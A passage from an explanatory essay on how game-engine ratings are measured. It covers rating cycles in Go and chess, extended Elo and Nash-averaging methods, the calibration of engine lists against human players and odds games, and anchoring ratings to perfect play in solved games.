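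The other weakness Wu described is a single opening, a corner sequence called Mi Yuting's flying dagger. It contains at least five or six traps that self-trained programs have trouble learning. In some pairings, perhaps 30 percent of games enter this sequence, and the two programs' move preferences may lead the same program into the same trap every time. If that program loses all of these games and the two are otherwise equal, the score is 65 to 35, which corresponds to a rating gap of 108 points. That gap would not carry over to a pairing with an opponent that never plays the sequence. Adding some randomness to the programs' moves often fails to help, because they favor the losing line so strongly.

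To address the opening problem, Wu suggested starting games from a large sample of positions taken from about move 20 of professional games, and playing them in game pairs, as chess testers do. Yamashita said he would consider a separate server for this. But Wu thought the opening was the smaller problem, and that no choice of openings could smooth out the effect of ladders. He thought it mattered more to keep a variety of programs playing for years, so that each new generation plays the old ones.

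A member called uurtamo disagreed that the rating system was at fault, argued that nobody should adjust one to suit its players' eccentricities, and suggested removing GNU Go instead. Dan Schmidt replied that ratings exist to predict results, and that no single number per player can predict a cycle.

Yamashita had seen a similar shift in his ratings of professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman on his list, had scored 65 percent in 523 games against women and 18 percent in 163 games against men. He rated her at 1578 using all her games and at 1286, or 292 points lower, without the games against women. The sampling error on 163 games is only about 70 points either way, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Yamashita's explanation was that women and men rarely played each other, which left the two pools poorly connected.

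### Leela's flatter curve

On CGOS, a program's rating depended on which opponents were available. Leela Chess Zero's rating in 2018 depended on how strong they were. Laskos, in *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, played one Leela network against four groups of three conventional engines, with 72 games per group. He took the opponents' ratings from an independent list with very small error margins:

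| Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Lead over opponents | Implied rating for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3380 | 41.7% | −58 ± 46 | 3322 |
| 3069 | 59.7% | 68 ± 52 | 3137 |
| 2855 | 70.8% | 154 ± 63 | 3009 |
| 2274 | 92.4% | 433 ± 138 | 2707 |

The figure in the last column fell by 615 points as the opponents got weaker. It would have stayed about the same if Leela had followed the Elo curve. Christopher Whittington had noticed the same pattern in a tournament, where Leela lost about one game to each opponent, however strong the opponent was.

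Another forum member, Branko Radovanović, compared Leela to an engine that crashes in 20 percent of its games. Against equal opponents, such an engine scores 40 percent and seems 70 points weaker than it is. Against opponents 800 points weaker, it scores 79 percent instead of 99 and seems more than 550 points weaker. Leela sometimes blundered or failed to convert a winning position. Laskos estimated that this happened in 40 percent of its games against strong engines, and that in the rest it played at least as well as Stockfish. The same failure rate against every opponent can't explain the whole table, since Leela scored 92 percent against the weakest group. Laskos expected weak engines to punish fewer of its mistakes.

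Laskos found that a flatter curve fitted the results well. Replacing 400 with 1000 in the Elo formula gives Leela ratings of 3234, 3240 and 3240 against the first three groups. (His own figures are about 100 points higher, apparently because of an addition error.) Before the fourth match, he predicted that Leela would lead by 380 points on the ordinary scale. The measured lead was 433, and the difference was well within the margin of error. This prediction is better evidence for the flatter curve than the earlier fit, although 72 lopsided games are not a severe test.

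The flatter curve applies only to Leela's games against conventional engines. Those engines still followed the ordinary curve when they played each other, so a rating list could not use the new formula for everyone. Michel Van den Bergh suggested adding a blunder rate to the model, estimating it from the results, and then testing whether the gaps became additive. Leela played all of these games using an early network on one mid-range graphics card, so they don't show how current versions behave.

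### Where cycles occur as skill rises

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures the possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles. The paper argues that in most games people enjoy, the top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both the best and the worst play. If so, a single number would describe the best engines better than average ones.

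"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" first proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two Go programs could identify themselves to each other through a code in their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a table of results agreed in advance. They can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way, which is enough to build the cycle. No serious player would use these strategies, so we can learn little about real tournaments from the proof.

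The evidence for the shape of the top comes from experiments on several small games. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the results of every pairing. They then sorted the programs into layers of similar strength, which were largest in the middle and small at both ends. For Go, however, they used a three-by-three board, which makes a much simpler game than the one AlphaGo played.

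Two later papers report the same shape in games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games from two online chess sites, and *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both counted the three-player cycles that pass through each player or strategy, and *JiangJun* found the most at win rates between 40 and 60 percent. Arithmetic explains part of this, because a player in a three-player cycle must beat one of the other two and lose to the other. A player who beats 50 of 100 opponents can be in at most 2,500 cycles, one who beats 90 can be in at most 900, and one who beats all 100 can't be in any. The counts would therefore tend to peak in the middle even if style mattered equally at every level.

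The spinning top also allows cycles among programs stronger than people, because its narrow tip represents the best possible play, not the best play so far. Leela Zero, for example, was far stronger than any human but still lost to weak programs through ladders.

### Giving each player more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, which keeps the ordinary rating r and gives each player two more numbers, a and b, to describe its style. The predicted gap between players i and j is

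r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

The part in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so one player gains what the other loses. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and their style numbers place them at three evenly spaced points on a circle, the formula has each one beating the next by the same amount.

They tested this on results from seven versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which suggests moves).

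| Match | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, while the extended version predicted the right one in all three. But the extended version uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight programs, to fit only 28 pairings, so a close fit is not surprising.

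Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and use only two numbers per player. When the results are transitive, these can be rewritten as a strength u and a consistency v, and the predicted gap becomes

v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

If every player's consistency is 1, the method is the same as ordinary Elo. A player with low consistency loses more often to weaker opponents and beats stronger ones more often. The method was tested by hiding a fifth of the pairings in many sets of results and predicting them from the rest. On average, it predicted them better than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers per player. In games with purely random results, extra numbers per player made the predictions worse because the model fitted noise.

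Laskos's curve for Leela is a special case of this formula, with a consistency of 0.4 for Leela and 1 for conventional engines. The formula predicts smaller rating gaps between Leela versions when they play each other than when they play conventional engines, since 0.4 × 0.4 is only 0.16. But Leela's self-play ratings showed larger gaps than its games against other engines did. The thinking times differed, but this suggests that even two numbers per engine would not describe both kinds of match.

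These methods need many more games per pairing than Elo because they are meant to explain differences that Elo treats as noise. When Bertrand and colleagues applied their method to data from the chess site Lichess, the game came out as fully transitive only when they restricted the data to pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. CCRL's testers usually stop at 30 games. The results are also harder to interpret, because if the players form a cycle, two or three numbers per player can predict the matches but don't rank the players.

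### Duplicated players and Nash averaging

Copies of one player can distort a list even if every pairing has unlimited games. Brian Lee, in the CGOS discussion, illustrated the problem with an imaginary rock-paper-scissors server where one program always plays rock, one always plays paper and two always play scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues work through an equivalent example in which each winner scores 99 percent, a gap of 798 points. They rate each player by its average gap against the whole pool, including a gap of zero against itself:

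Rock: (−798 + 798 + 798 + 0) / 4 = 200

Paper: (798 − 798 − 798 + 0) / 4 = −200

Scissors: (798 − 798 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0

Rock is now rated 400 points above paper, which implies a score of 91 percent against paper, but it actually scores 1 percent. A maximum-likelihood fit makes a similar but smaller error, putting rock about 180 points above paper.

Nash averaging, their remedy, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weights come from a game in which two people each pick a program, or a random mix of programs, to play against the other's choice. They are a Nash equilibrium of this game, a mix that no other choice beats on average. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. With one scissors program, rock, paper and scissors each get a weight of one third. With two, rock and paper keep a third each, and each scissors program gets a sixth.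 Rock's rating is then −798/3 + 798/6 + 798/6 = 0, and the other ratings are also zero. They stay at zero however many copies are added.

The drawback is that most of the data may not affect the ratings. If one engine beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other engine's rating depends only on its games against that engine. For a weak engine, these games are lopsided, and lopsided games give the least precise measure of a gap. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied the method to ten teams of simulated football players and found that only three had any weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the same objection for tests made up of tasks, where a few tasks may decide the ratings despite many other results. It also notes that copies can still be used to manipulate multidimensional Elo.

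The ratings can also jump when results change only slightly. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the first player leads the second by about 260 points, the second leads the third by the same amount, and the first and third are almost equal. If the third has a tiny edge over the first, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If the first has the edge instead, it gets all the weight and the second player's rating drops by 260 points. Finding out which of the two is ahead could take hundreds of thousands of games.

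Nash averaging works for contests between two sides. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends its protection against copies to any number of sides, whose interests may conflict or align. The paper proves that an exact copy gets the same rating as the original and leaves every other rating unchanged. The ratings come from a different kind of equilibrium, which a computer can find by solving a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem.

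Marris and colleagues tried the method on 18 tasks from LiveBench, a test of language models, by treating each comparison as a contest among two models and a task. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) tied for first place because each was better than the others at some task. They regard the tie as an advantage, since ranking the four would require deciding which tasks matter most, but a user who wants a single winner would still have to decide that. The method also needs a score for every model on every task, and unlike Elo gaps, its ratings do not convert into an expected score.

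Engine pools rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain successive versions of one engine, which share most of their strengths and weaknesses. The proofs for Nash averaging and deviation ratings do not cover these near-copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested equilibrium ratings with up to 1,000 nearly identical prompts chosen to skew the results. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while Elo ratings became more and more distorted. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a related result for the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on people's preferences between answers. Adding near-duplicate answers can change what the standard method learns, but a weighted version provably limits the change if similar answers get similar preferences.

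## Tying engine ratings back to human players

Comparing an engine's rating with Magnus Carlsen's requires games that link the engine and human rating pools, and the link must still hold for engines that have never played a person. Testers have started from old games between people and engines, then used games between engines to extend those results to newer ones. They have also used servers where both people and programs play, and matches in which the engine's handicap is large enough to make the games close.

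### The human games behind the Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF, ran the best-known engine list before CCRL. According to a 1995 SSDF guide, its members had arranged several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people and used the results to set the overall level of the list's ratings. That level followed the Swedish rating system, and SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher. SSDF noted that such games were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved.

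Every recorded correction to the rating level was downward. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, the association lowered the ratings on its list six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total, and by another 100 points in 2000.

Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the SSDF chairman's explanation of the last correction. Since 1991, SSDF had based the level of its ratings on 337 games against Swedish players, all from 1987 to 1991. By 2000 the best programs were doing worse against people than their ratings implied. SSDF compared its list with recent games against players with international ratings, concluded that its ratings were about 100 points too high, and lowered them all by that amount. The chairman did not know whether the cause was a difference between Swedish and international ratings, people learning how to play against computers,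 or a "spreading effect" in games between computers.

The new link rested on only 115 games, which SSDF took from a collection by Chris Carson. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games from the same collection. In those games, 30 combinations of program and hardware scored 64.3 percent against people with an average rating of 2419. He estimated the programs' average rating at 2542, with a 95 percent interval from 2504 to 2579. With 115 games, the margin of error would be about 45 points either way, and an error of that size would shift every rating on the list.

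The wiki records no later correction. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, about 1,400 times the number of games used to set the list's level in 2000.

### Where CCRL's level came from

CCRL based its rating level on SSDF's. In June 2010, Neuhäusler asked the testers in *Question to the members of the ranking lists* how they had chosen their starting values, and Graham Banks replied that CCRL had calibrated its list to 14 engines from SSDF's list of 24 November 2006. Human games therefore affected CCRL's scale only indirectly. In 2000, SSDF used results from games people had played against programs in the late 1990s. Six years of engine games then linked SSDF's level to the 14 engines, and CCRL has since used its own games to maintain the level.

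Other lists had even looser links to human play. CEGT fixed the engine Shredder 9.1 at 2750, under an old agreement between rating lists. The founders of two newer lists chose 2800 for Shredder 12, partly because they thought no single engine could realistically reach 3000. One founder had also asked a German grandmaster, who guessed that the engine Rybka 3 played at about 2900 on an ordinary computer.

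Ratings on an engine list can also change without any new evidence about human players. When CCRL changed its draw setting in January 2024, the engine Rustic lost about 120 points, and its supposed human equivalent fell too.

### How the link decays

Even if SSDF's level was exactly right in 2000 for programs rated about 2600, every later engine's place on the human scale depends on the rating gaps measured between engines. If 100 points between engines correspond to only 75 points against people, an engine rated 400 points above the old programs is overrated by 100 points, and one rated 1,200 points above them is overrated by 300. More engine games can't reveal this error, because they measure only the gaps between engines.

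Sonas saw signs of such stretching in 2003. The top programs had gained 200 points on SSDF's list over about three years, but their performance against people had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. He suggested that searching 17 moves deep instead of 15 helps a lot against another computer but matters less against a person, who is not looking nearly that far ahead. He also suggested that developers could study older commercial programs and prepare openings to beat them, which would gain little against people.

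Results against human players were also a poor guide to engines' future progress. Sonas concluded that nothing suggested computers would soon pull ahead of the top grandmasters, but Hydra decisively beat Michael Adams less than two years later, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik the year after that.

Ratko Tomic had described the stretching three years earlier. He thought the list's top programs were rated too high and its bottom programs too low, because programs of the time shared the same strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in how well they did the same things. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers. With 300, a score of 76 percent would count as a gap of 150 points instead of 200. SSDF instead subtracted 100 points from every rating, which corrected the level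 but did not narrow the gaps.

Larry Kaufman made a similar proposal in Neuhäusler's thread. From the history of SSDF's list, he estimated that gaps between engines should shrink to about three-quarters of their size. The reader first picks a level at which the list seems right for people, perhaps between 2700 and 2800 for CCRL, and then moves each rating a quarter of the way towards it. Applied to the 3792 of Stockfish 17.1 on the Blitz list of May 2026, with 2750 as the fixed level, this gives

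2750 + 0.75 × (3792 − 2750) = 3532

Setting the fixed level at 2700 or 2800 would change the result by only about 12 points. The result depends much more on the factor, and would be 3271 if rating gaps should be halved. Kaufman took his factor from programs that people could still play on roughly equal terms, and nobody has measured it for engines 1,000 points stronger.

Testers disagree about the direction of the error. In the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, one player thought CCRL's ratings matched human ones at around 2500 to 2700 but were much too high for weaker engines. He usually beat Micro-Max, which CCRL rated at 1900, and put its human rating at no more than 1500. By his account, CCRL's rating gaps in this range are narrower than the human ones. But he often won by repeating an earlier game, because Micro-Max plays the same moves each time.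 His results may reflect how easily people exploit weak engines, and they are little evidence about ratings at the top of the list.

John Kominek, in the thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), gave an example of how ratings can go wrong above an anchor. In January 2023 he rated several Stockfish versions in one large tournament, with limits of up to about 262,000 positions per move, and tied the scale to the CCRL rating of an older engine, Gaviota. Above that limit, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller limits, up to 537 million positions. Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4000 on this scale, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at about 3600.

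The order was wrong. Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both examined 537 million positions per move. When he later matched versions 10 and 11 directly at that limit, even version 11, which had ranked lower, won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475. He traced the problem to the newer versions' ability to always avoid losing from certain starting positions. Even a weaker copy therefore drew some of its games, which limited the measured gap between copies. Although all the versions had the same anchor, the chains of games above it produced errors of hundreds of points.

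### The opponents people chose for the programs

Even in the years when people and programs met regularly, a program's human-scale rating depended on which people it played. In 2003 Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in both a grandmaster tournament and a weaker event at the same venue in Argentina. The opponents' average ratings differed by 120 points, so the same score gives a performance rating of about 2740 in the first event and 2620 in the second. With only ten games in each, chance could easily explain the difference. But Sonas (2003) reported the same pattern more widely in *Computers vs computers and humans*. The strongest programs did worse than the rating formula predicts when they were rated more than 100 points above their opponents, and better than it predicts against players rated above 2600.

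Laskos later found the same flatter curve for Leela against conventional engines. A flatter curve makes a calibration depend on which human players are in the sample. Sonas pointed out that more than 80 percent of the players in the games behind SSDF's correction were rated below 2550, so those games were weak evidence of how programs would do against elite players.

### Servers where people and programs mix

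Online servers seem to offer a better link between engine and human ratings, since people and programs can play there every day. On Lichess, a free chess site, programs play under accounts marked as bots, and their ratings appear on the same scale as everyone else's.

In Kaufman's thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (2021), Amanj Sherwany reported that his engine Zahak had a blitz rating of about 2400 on Lichess, where it ran on four processors, and 3270 on CCRL, where it had only one. Most Lichess bots running Stockfish were rated around 2600. Zahak's rated Lichess games were mostly against other bots, since people usually chose unrated games against it. Sherwany attributed its low rating there to the Stockfish bots, which kept beating home-made engines like his.

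A shared server can still have two separate scales. Suppose, as a simplification, that every new account starts at 1500 and the winner of a game gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up. If bots play only bots and people play only people, each group's average stays at 1500, no matter how strong the bots are. Occasional games between the groups pull the bots' ratings up, but only slowly if most of those games are unrated.

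This explains why bots' ratings may be too low, but not why they are so close together. They were still compressed in 2026. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that runs bots on Lichess to connect its engine list with the site, rated Stockfish 18 at 3582 on its list, compared with about 3000 on Lichess. At the low end, a bot running Reckless was rated 1366 on the list and between 1600 and 1800 on Lichess. The gap between the two bots was about 2,200 points on the engine list but only about 1,200 to 1,400 on Lichess, so adding a constant to the engine ratings can't convert them to Lichess ratings.

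*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reports the largest known gap between a single program's rating against people and its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and let it choose moves without looking ahead. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against bots, a difference of 596 points.

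Ruoss and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the difference between the two ratings: the pools rarely mix, people tend to resign lost positions while bots play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win, and bots might punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If the last two are right, merging the pools would not bring the ratings together.

A few bots play mostly against humans and could link human and engine ratings. One contributor to Kaufman's thread examined MiniHuman, a bot with a blitz rating of 2433 from 1,297 games. It had played only one other bot, seven times. He proposed running the same network under CCRL's conditions to tie the two scales together at that level. However, 24 of MiniHuman's 141 opponents had broken the site's rules, which forbid computer help among other things. The link would also be at only about 2400, far below the engines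 that people want to place on the human scale.

### What a direct link looks like

Engine ratings can be tied to human players much more reliably in games where people still sometimes win. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies across a grid, see only the area near their territory, and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics cards and entered it in the public two-player ranking.

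The program came first in all ten weekly standings over two months and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. When Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, the program still came first. It beat one of the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and the other 32 to 18.

These scores give finite rating gaps with usable margins of error. The first implies a lead of 180 Elo points, give or take about 50, and the second a lead of 100, give or take 100. The first match leaves no real doubt that the winner was stronger. The second alone would be modest evidence, because an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about one time in 30.

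"Superhuman" here means better than the best players in a community of several thousand, at a game that allows half a second per turn. Chess has a far larger and older pool of experts. But the program's lead over its strongest human opponents has a known margin of error, whereas nobody knows Stockfish's lead over Carlsen to within several hundred points.

### Giving the engine a handicap

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight. Developers of Leela Chess Zero put a bot called LeelaKnightOdds on Lichess, and after about three months they estimated how well it played against strong people without one of its knights. These are the figures from Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024:

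| Time for each player | Games | Lichess rating | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid (5 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, or longer) | about 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds to 5 plus 3) | about 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet (1 minute plus 1 second) | about 180 | above 3400 | none |

Leela did better at faster speeds because extra time helps the person with the extra knight more than it helps Leela. In bullet, Leela won 178 games, drew two and lost none against opponents with an average rating of 2560. That score implies a lead of about 900 rating points, but such a lopsided result gives only a rough estimate.

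The rapid and blitz results were closer, but few opponents had FIDE ratings above 2500. The developers were unsure whether the estimates held for stronger players.

A stricter test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem for games with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. There was prize money, and the players sat together in one place, which ruled out computer help. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results:

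| Leela's handicap | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Two knights | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1743 |
| Knight | 2 | 0 | 0 | no finite value |

The rook figure is based on 31 games, so its margin of error is about 110 points either way. It may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who received rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. The organisers estimated, from only two games at the event and their earlier experience, that knight odds would be an even match for a player rated about 2600.

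Leela's performance again depended on the opposition. Its performance rating was 2417 over 17 games against the stronger players, and the totals imply about 2210 over the other 14. Leela's developers regard this as normal for their odds bots, which often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. With so few games, the difference of about 210 points is suggestive but could be luck.

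### Who plays the odds bots, and how

The online bots passed one million games in December 2025, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. But the players choose the handicap, the time limit and when to stop. Someone who finds queen odds hopeless may leave after two games or play hundreds more. One user played more than a thousand games against LeelaPieceOdds, a bot that offers many handicaps, and produced a visible spike in its results at one rating level.

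Self-selection among strong players favours the bot. In the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Brunetti, 2024), Kaufman said that only strong grandmasters playing rapid had scored about half the points at rook or knight odds, and that most preferred "to lose at blitz". Uri Blass doubted this for rook odds and listed 16 accounts that had recently won at least one game. A list of winners doesn't show how often they lost. One of the accounts, rated 2502, had won one game, drawn six and lost 44.

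The Jerusalem results suffer less from self-selection, even though there were only 38 games.

### Networks trained to beat people

The odds bots also do not play like ordinary engines. At first, the developers used normal Leela networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Volunteers later trained networks specifically for odds games, and these were much stronger at odds. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, described the method in December 2025. A Leela network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing against networks trained to imitate human moves. The two never swap roles, so the new network learns odds play for one side and human play for the other.

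During a game, part of the search continues to model the opponent as playing at that human level. Without this assumption, the engine finds the refutation of each trap and stops setting traps. Expecting the refutation is right against an equal engine, but the trap may be the best chance against a person who will probably miss the refutation.

Kaufman explained the principle with a position from the Liang match that was lost for the engine. One move gave up a rook, and the other allowed a forced checkmate that even a grandmaster might overlook. Both moves lose against perfect play, but the second is more likely to save the game against a person.

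An odds result therefore measures a mixture of general chess strength and skill at exploiting human mistakes. Better training for odds games can raise the result by hundreds of points even if the engine would score no better against Stockfish. Kaufman also tests new versions mainly against the human-like networks, so gains in those tests may overstate gains against real people, for the same reason that self-play ratings overstate gains.

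### What a knight is worth in rating points

Converting an even result at odds into a rating without odds requires knowing how many rating points the odds are worth, which is hard to determine. If Leela without a knight is equal to a player rated 2600, and a knight is worth K rating points, then Leela with all its pieces should be rated 2600 + K.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, from December 2024, counts a knight as 3 points of material and a queen as 9, and equates each point with roughly 70 Elo. Other figures from the same project imply much higher values. In early 2024, Leela's rapid performance on Lichess was about 2800 at knight odds and 1800 at queen odds, a difference of 167 rating points per point of material. After the Jerusalem event, the developers estimated that Leela would be evenly matched with a 2600-rated player at knight odds and a 2400-rated player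 at rook odds. They also revised the values of the knight and rook to 3 and 4, which makes the difference 200 rating points per point of material.

| Source of the exchange rate | Elo per point of material | Value of a knight | Implied rating without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to LeelaPieceOdds, December 2024 | 70 | 210 | 2810 |
| Knight and queen odds, early 2024 | 167 | 500 | 3100 |
| Knight and rook odds, after Jerusalem | 200 | 600 | 3200 |

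The first answer would place Leela below Carlsen's peak of 2882, which is absurd. The bots changed between these estimates, and the second rate uses Lichess points instead of FIDE ones. A deeper problem is that the value of a knight depends on how well both sides play.

Suppose that two players are equally good, and that their mistakes over a whole game tip the balance towards one of them by a random amount. Measured in pawns, this amount follows a normal distribution with an average of zero. Ignoring draws, the player who starts a knight down wins only if the mistakes favour that player by more than three pawns:

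| Standard deviation of the balance, in pawns | Score of the player a knight down | Value of the knight in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 84 |
| 3 | 16% | 290 |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 650 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,150 |

Beginners often lose several pieces in a game, so one missing knight barely affects their results. Between two top engines, the side without a knight would lose almost every game, and the knight's value in rating points has no upper limit.

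Neither end of this table applies to Leela against a 2600 player. The relevant value is the difference between Leela's performance against such players with the knight and without it. Measuring it would require games in which Leela has all its pieces, which are the lopsided games that odds were supposed to replace. Intermediate handicaps, such as a single pawn, would make each step easier to measure, but the last step would still require a match without odds.

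Go players have long used handicap stones, which the weaker side places on the board before the game begins. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third with two stones. The one win each at two stones suggests an even match at that handicap, with a margin of error of nearly 500 Elo points either way because there were only two games. Converting the stones into rating points would raise the same problem as converting a knight handicap in chess.

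Odds games can still set a lower limit on an engine's strength on the human scale. Between February and December 2025, Leela played 59 blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909 with a margin of error of about 90 points. Having the rook would surely not make Leela weaker, so its blitz strength against such players is probably above 2800, although the grandmasters chose when to play. CCRL's Blitz list rates leading engines close to 3800, but no games against people show where between 2800 and 3800 these engines would fall on the human scale.

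## Measuring against perfect play or a fixed judge of moves

Games against people anchor an engine rating scale at its lower end, but the link weakens as engines improve. Perfect play would anchor the upper end, since no engine can surpass it. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result its position guarantees. Researchers have used this anchor in games small enough for a computer to solve. Nobody has solved chess, so researchers have instead used an engine as a fixed judge and rated chess players by the quality of their moves.

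### Hex with perfect play at zero

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game can't end in a draw, and with perfect play the player who moves first always wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. On each board, every version played every other 1,024 times, half the games with each colour. These games determined the gaps between ratings. Only the top versions also played MoHex, whose rating Jones set to zero. They scored about half the points in 128 games, so their ratings are close to zero and those of all weaker versions are negative. If the 128 games were independent, they put the top versions within about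 60 points of perfect play.

This anchor lets a tester interpret a rating curve that levels off. In an ordinary pool, a plateau may mean that training has stalled or that the network already plays perfectly. On Jones's scale, perfect play is rated zero, so a network that levels off at −300 has stalled. Below perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much computation to reach perfect play.

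The anchor also makes it possible to measure the rating gap between random and perfect play. Jones reports that this gap grows by 500 points with each step in board size, but the line he fitted to random play falls by only 270 points a step. That line puts random play about 240 points below perfect play on the 3×3 board and about 1,860 below on the 9×9 board. Nobody could check the larger figure in a direct match, since it implies that random play wins about one game in 45,000. The figure depends on the programs rated in between, and a different set might give a different result if the gaps between programs are not additive.

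Perfect play does not have a single rating against weak opponents. The second player in Hex starts in a lost position, where every move counts as perfect because none can make the result worse. A program that chooses moves that are hard to answer from this position will beat weak players more often than one that moves at random there, although both are playing perfectly. Jones largely avoided this problem by playing MoHex only against the top networks.

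### Weakened solvers for Connect Four

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained networks of different sizes to play Connect Four. They rated 1,326 trained programs from games against one another. A tenfold increase in network size added about 350 points, until the ratings of the largest networks levelled off. To find out why, Neumann and Gros played the programs against a solver that plays perfectly. The largest networks were within 10 points of the solver, so they had almost no room left to improve.

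However, the solver was a poor opponent for rating the weak programs, because a perfect player makes the usual problem of lopsided matches as severe as possible. The worst program with a finite rating was almost 1,200 points below the solver and should win about one game in a thousand against it. Several others never won and got a rating of minus infinity.

Neumann and Gros therefore made weaker versions of the solver. For every legal move a, the solver gives a value q(a). If the move leads to a forced win, the value is 42 minus the number of turns the win takes. If it leads to a forced loss, the value has a minus sign. A weakened solver picks its move at random, with probabilities proportional to

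e^(q(a)/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that one move wins in 22 turns, another wins in 24, and a third loses in 32. Their values are 20, 18 and −10, which gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Faster win | Slower win | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 54% | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 36% | 27% |

The solver plays perfectly at zero temperature and randomly at a very high one. With enough temperatures in between, every trained program has opponents near its own strength, and games among those opponents connect them to perfect play.

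When Neumann and Gros recalculated the ratings without any games between two trained programs, the gain from a larger network was almost unchanged. The original ratings came from a pool of closely related programs, so this is good evidence that self-play inflation did not cause the trend. But the weakened solvers are closely related too. They all use the same strategy with different amounts of randomness, and a trained network probably makes other kinds of mistakes. Neumann and Gros suspect that this bias explains why the ratings of small networks were somewhat more scattered on the new scale.

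For Pentago, a game with far more possible moves, they had no solver that could play whole games. So they gave their best program ten times the usual search and restricted its moves before the 18th turn to those in a 4-terabyte database of perfect play. The resulting opponent was nearly perfect, and the ratings again levelled off close to its rating.

A program can also be tested without playing games, by counting how often it agrees with the solver. Neumann and Gros did this with Connect Four positions from games of random moves and found that agreement predicted playing strength poorly. Larger networks chose the solver's moves somewhat more often, but even the largest stayed far from full agreement. The networks' error in predicting the winner fell with size and then rose again.

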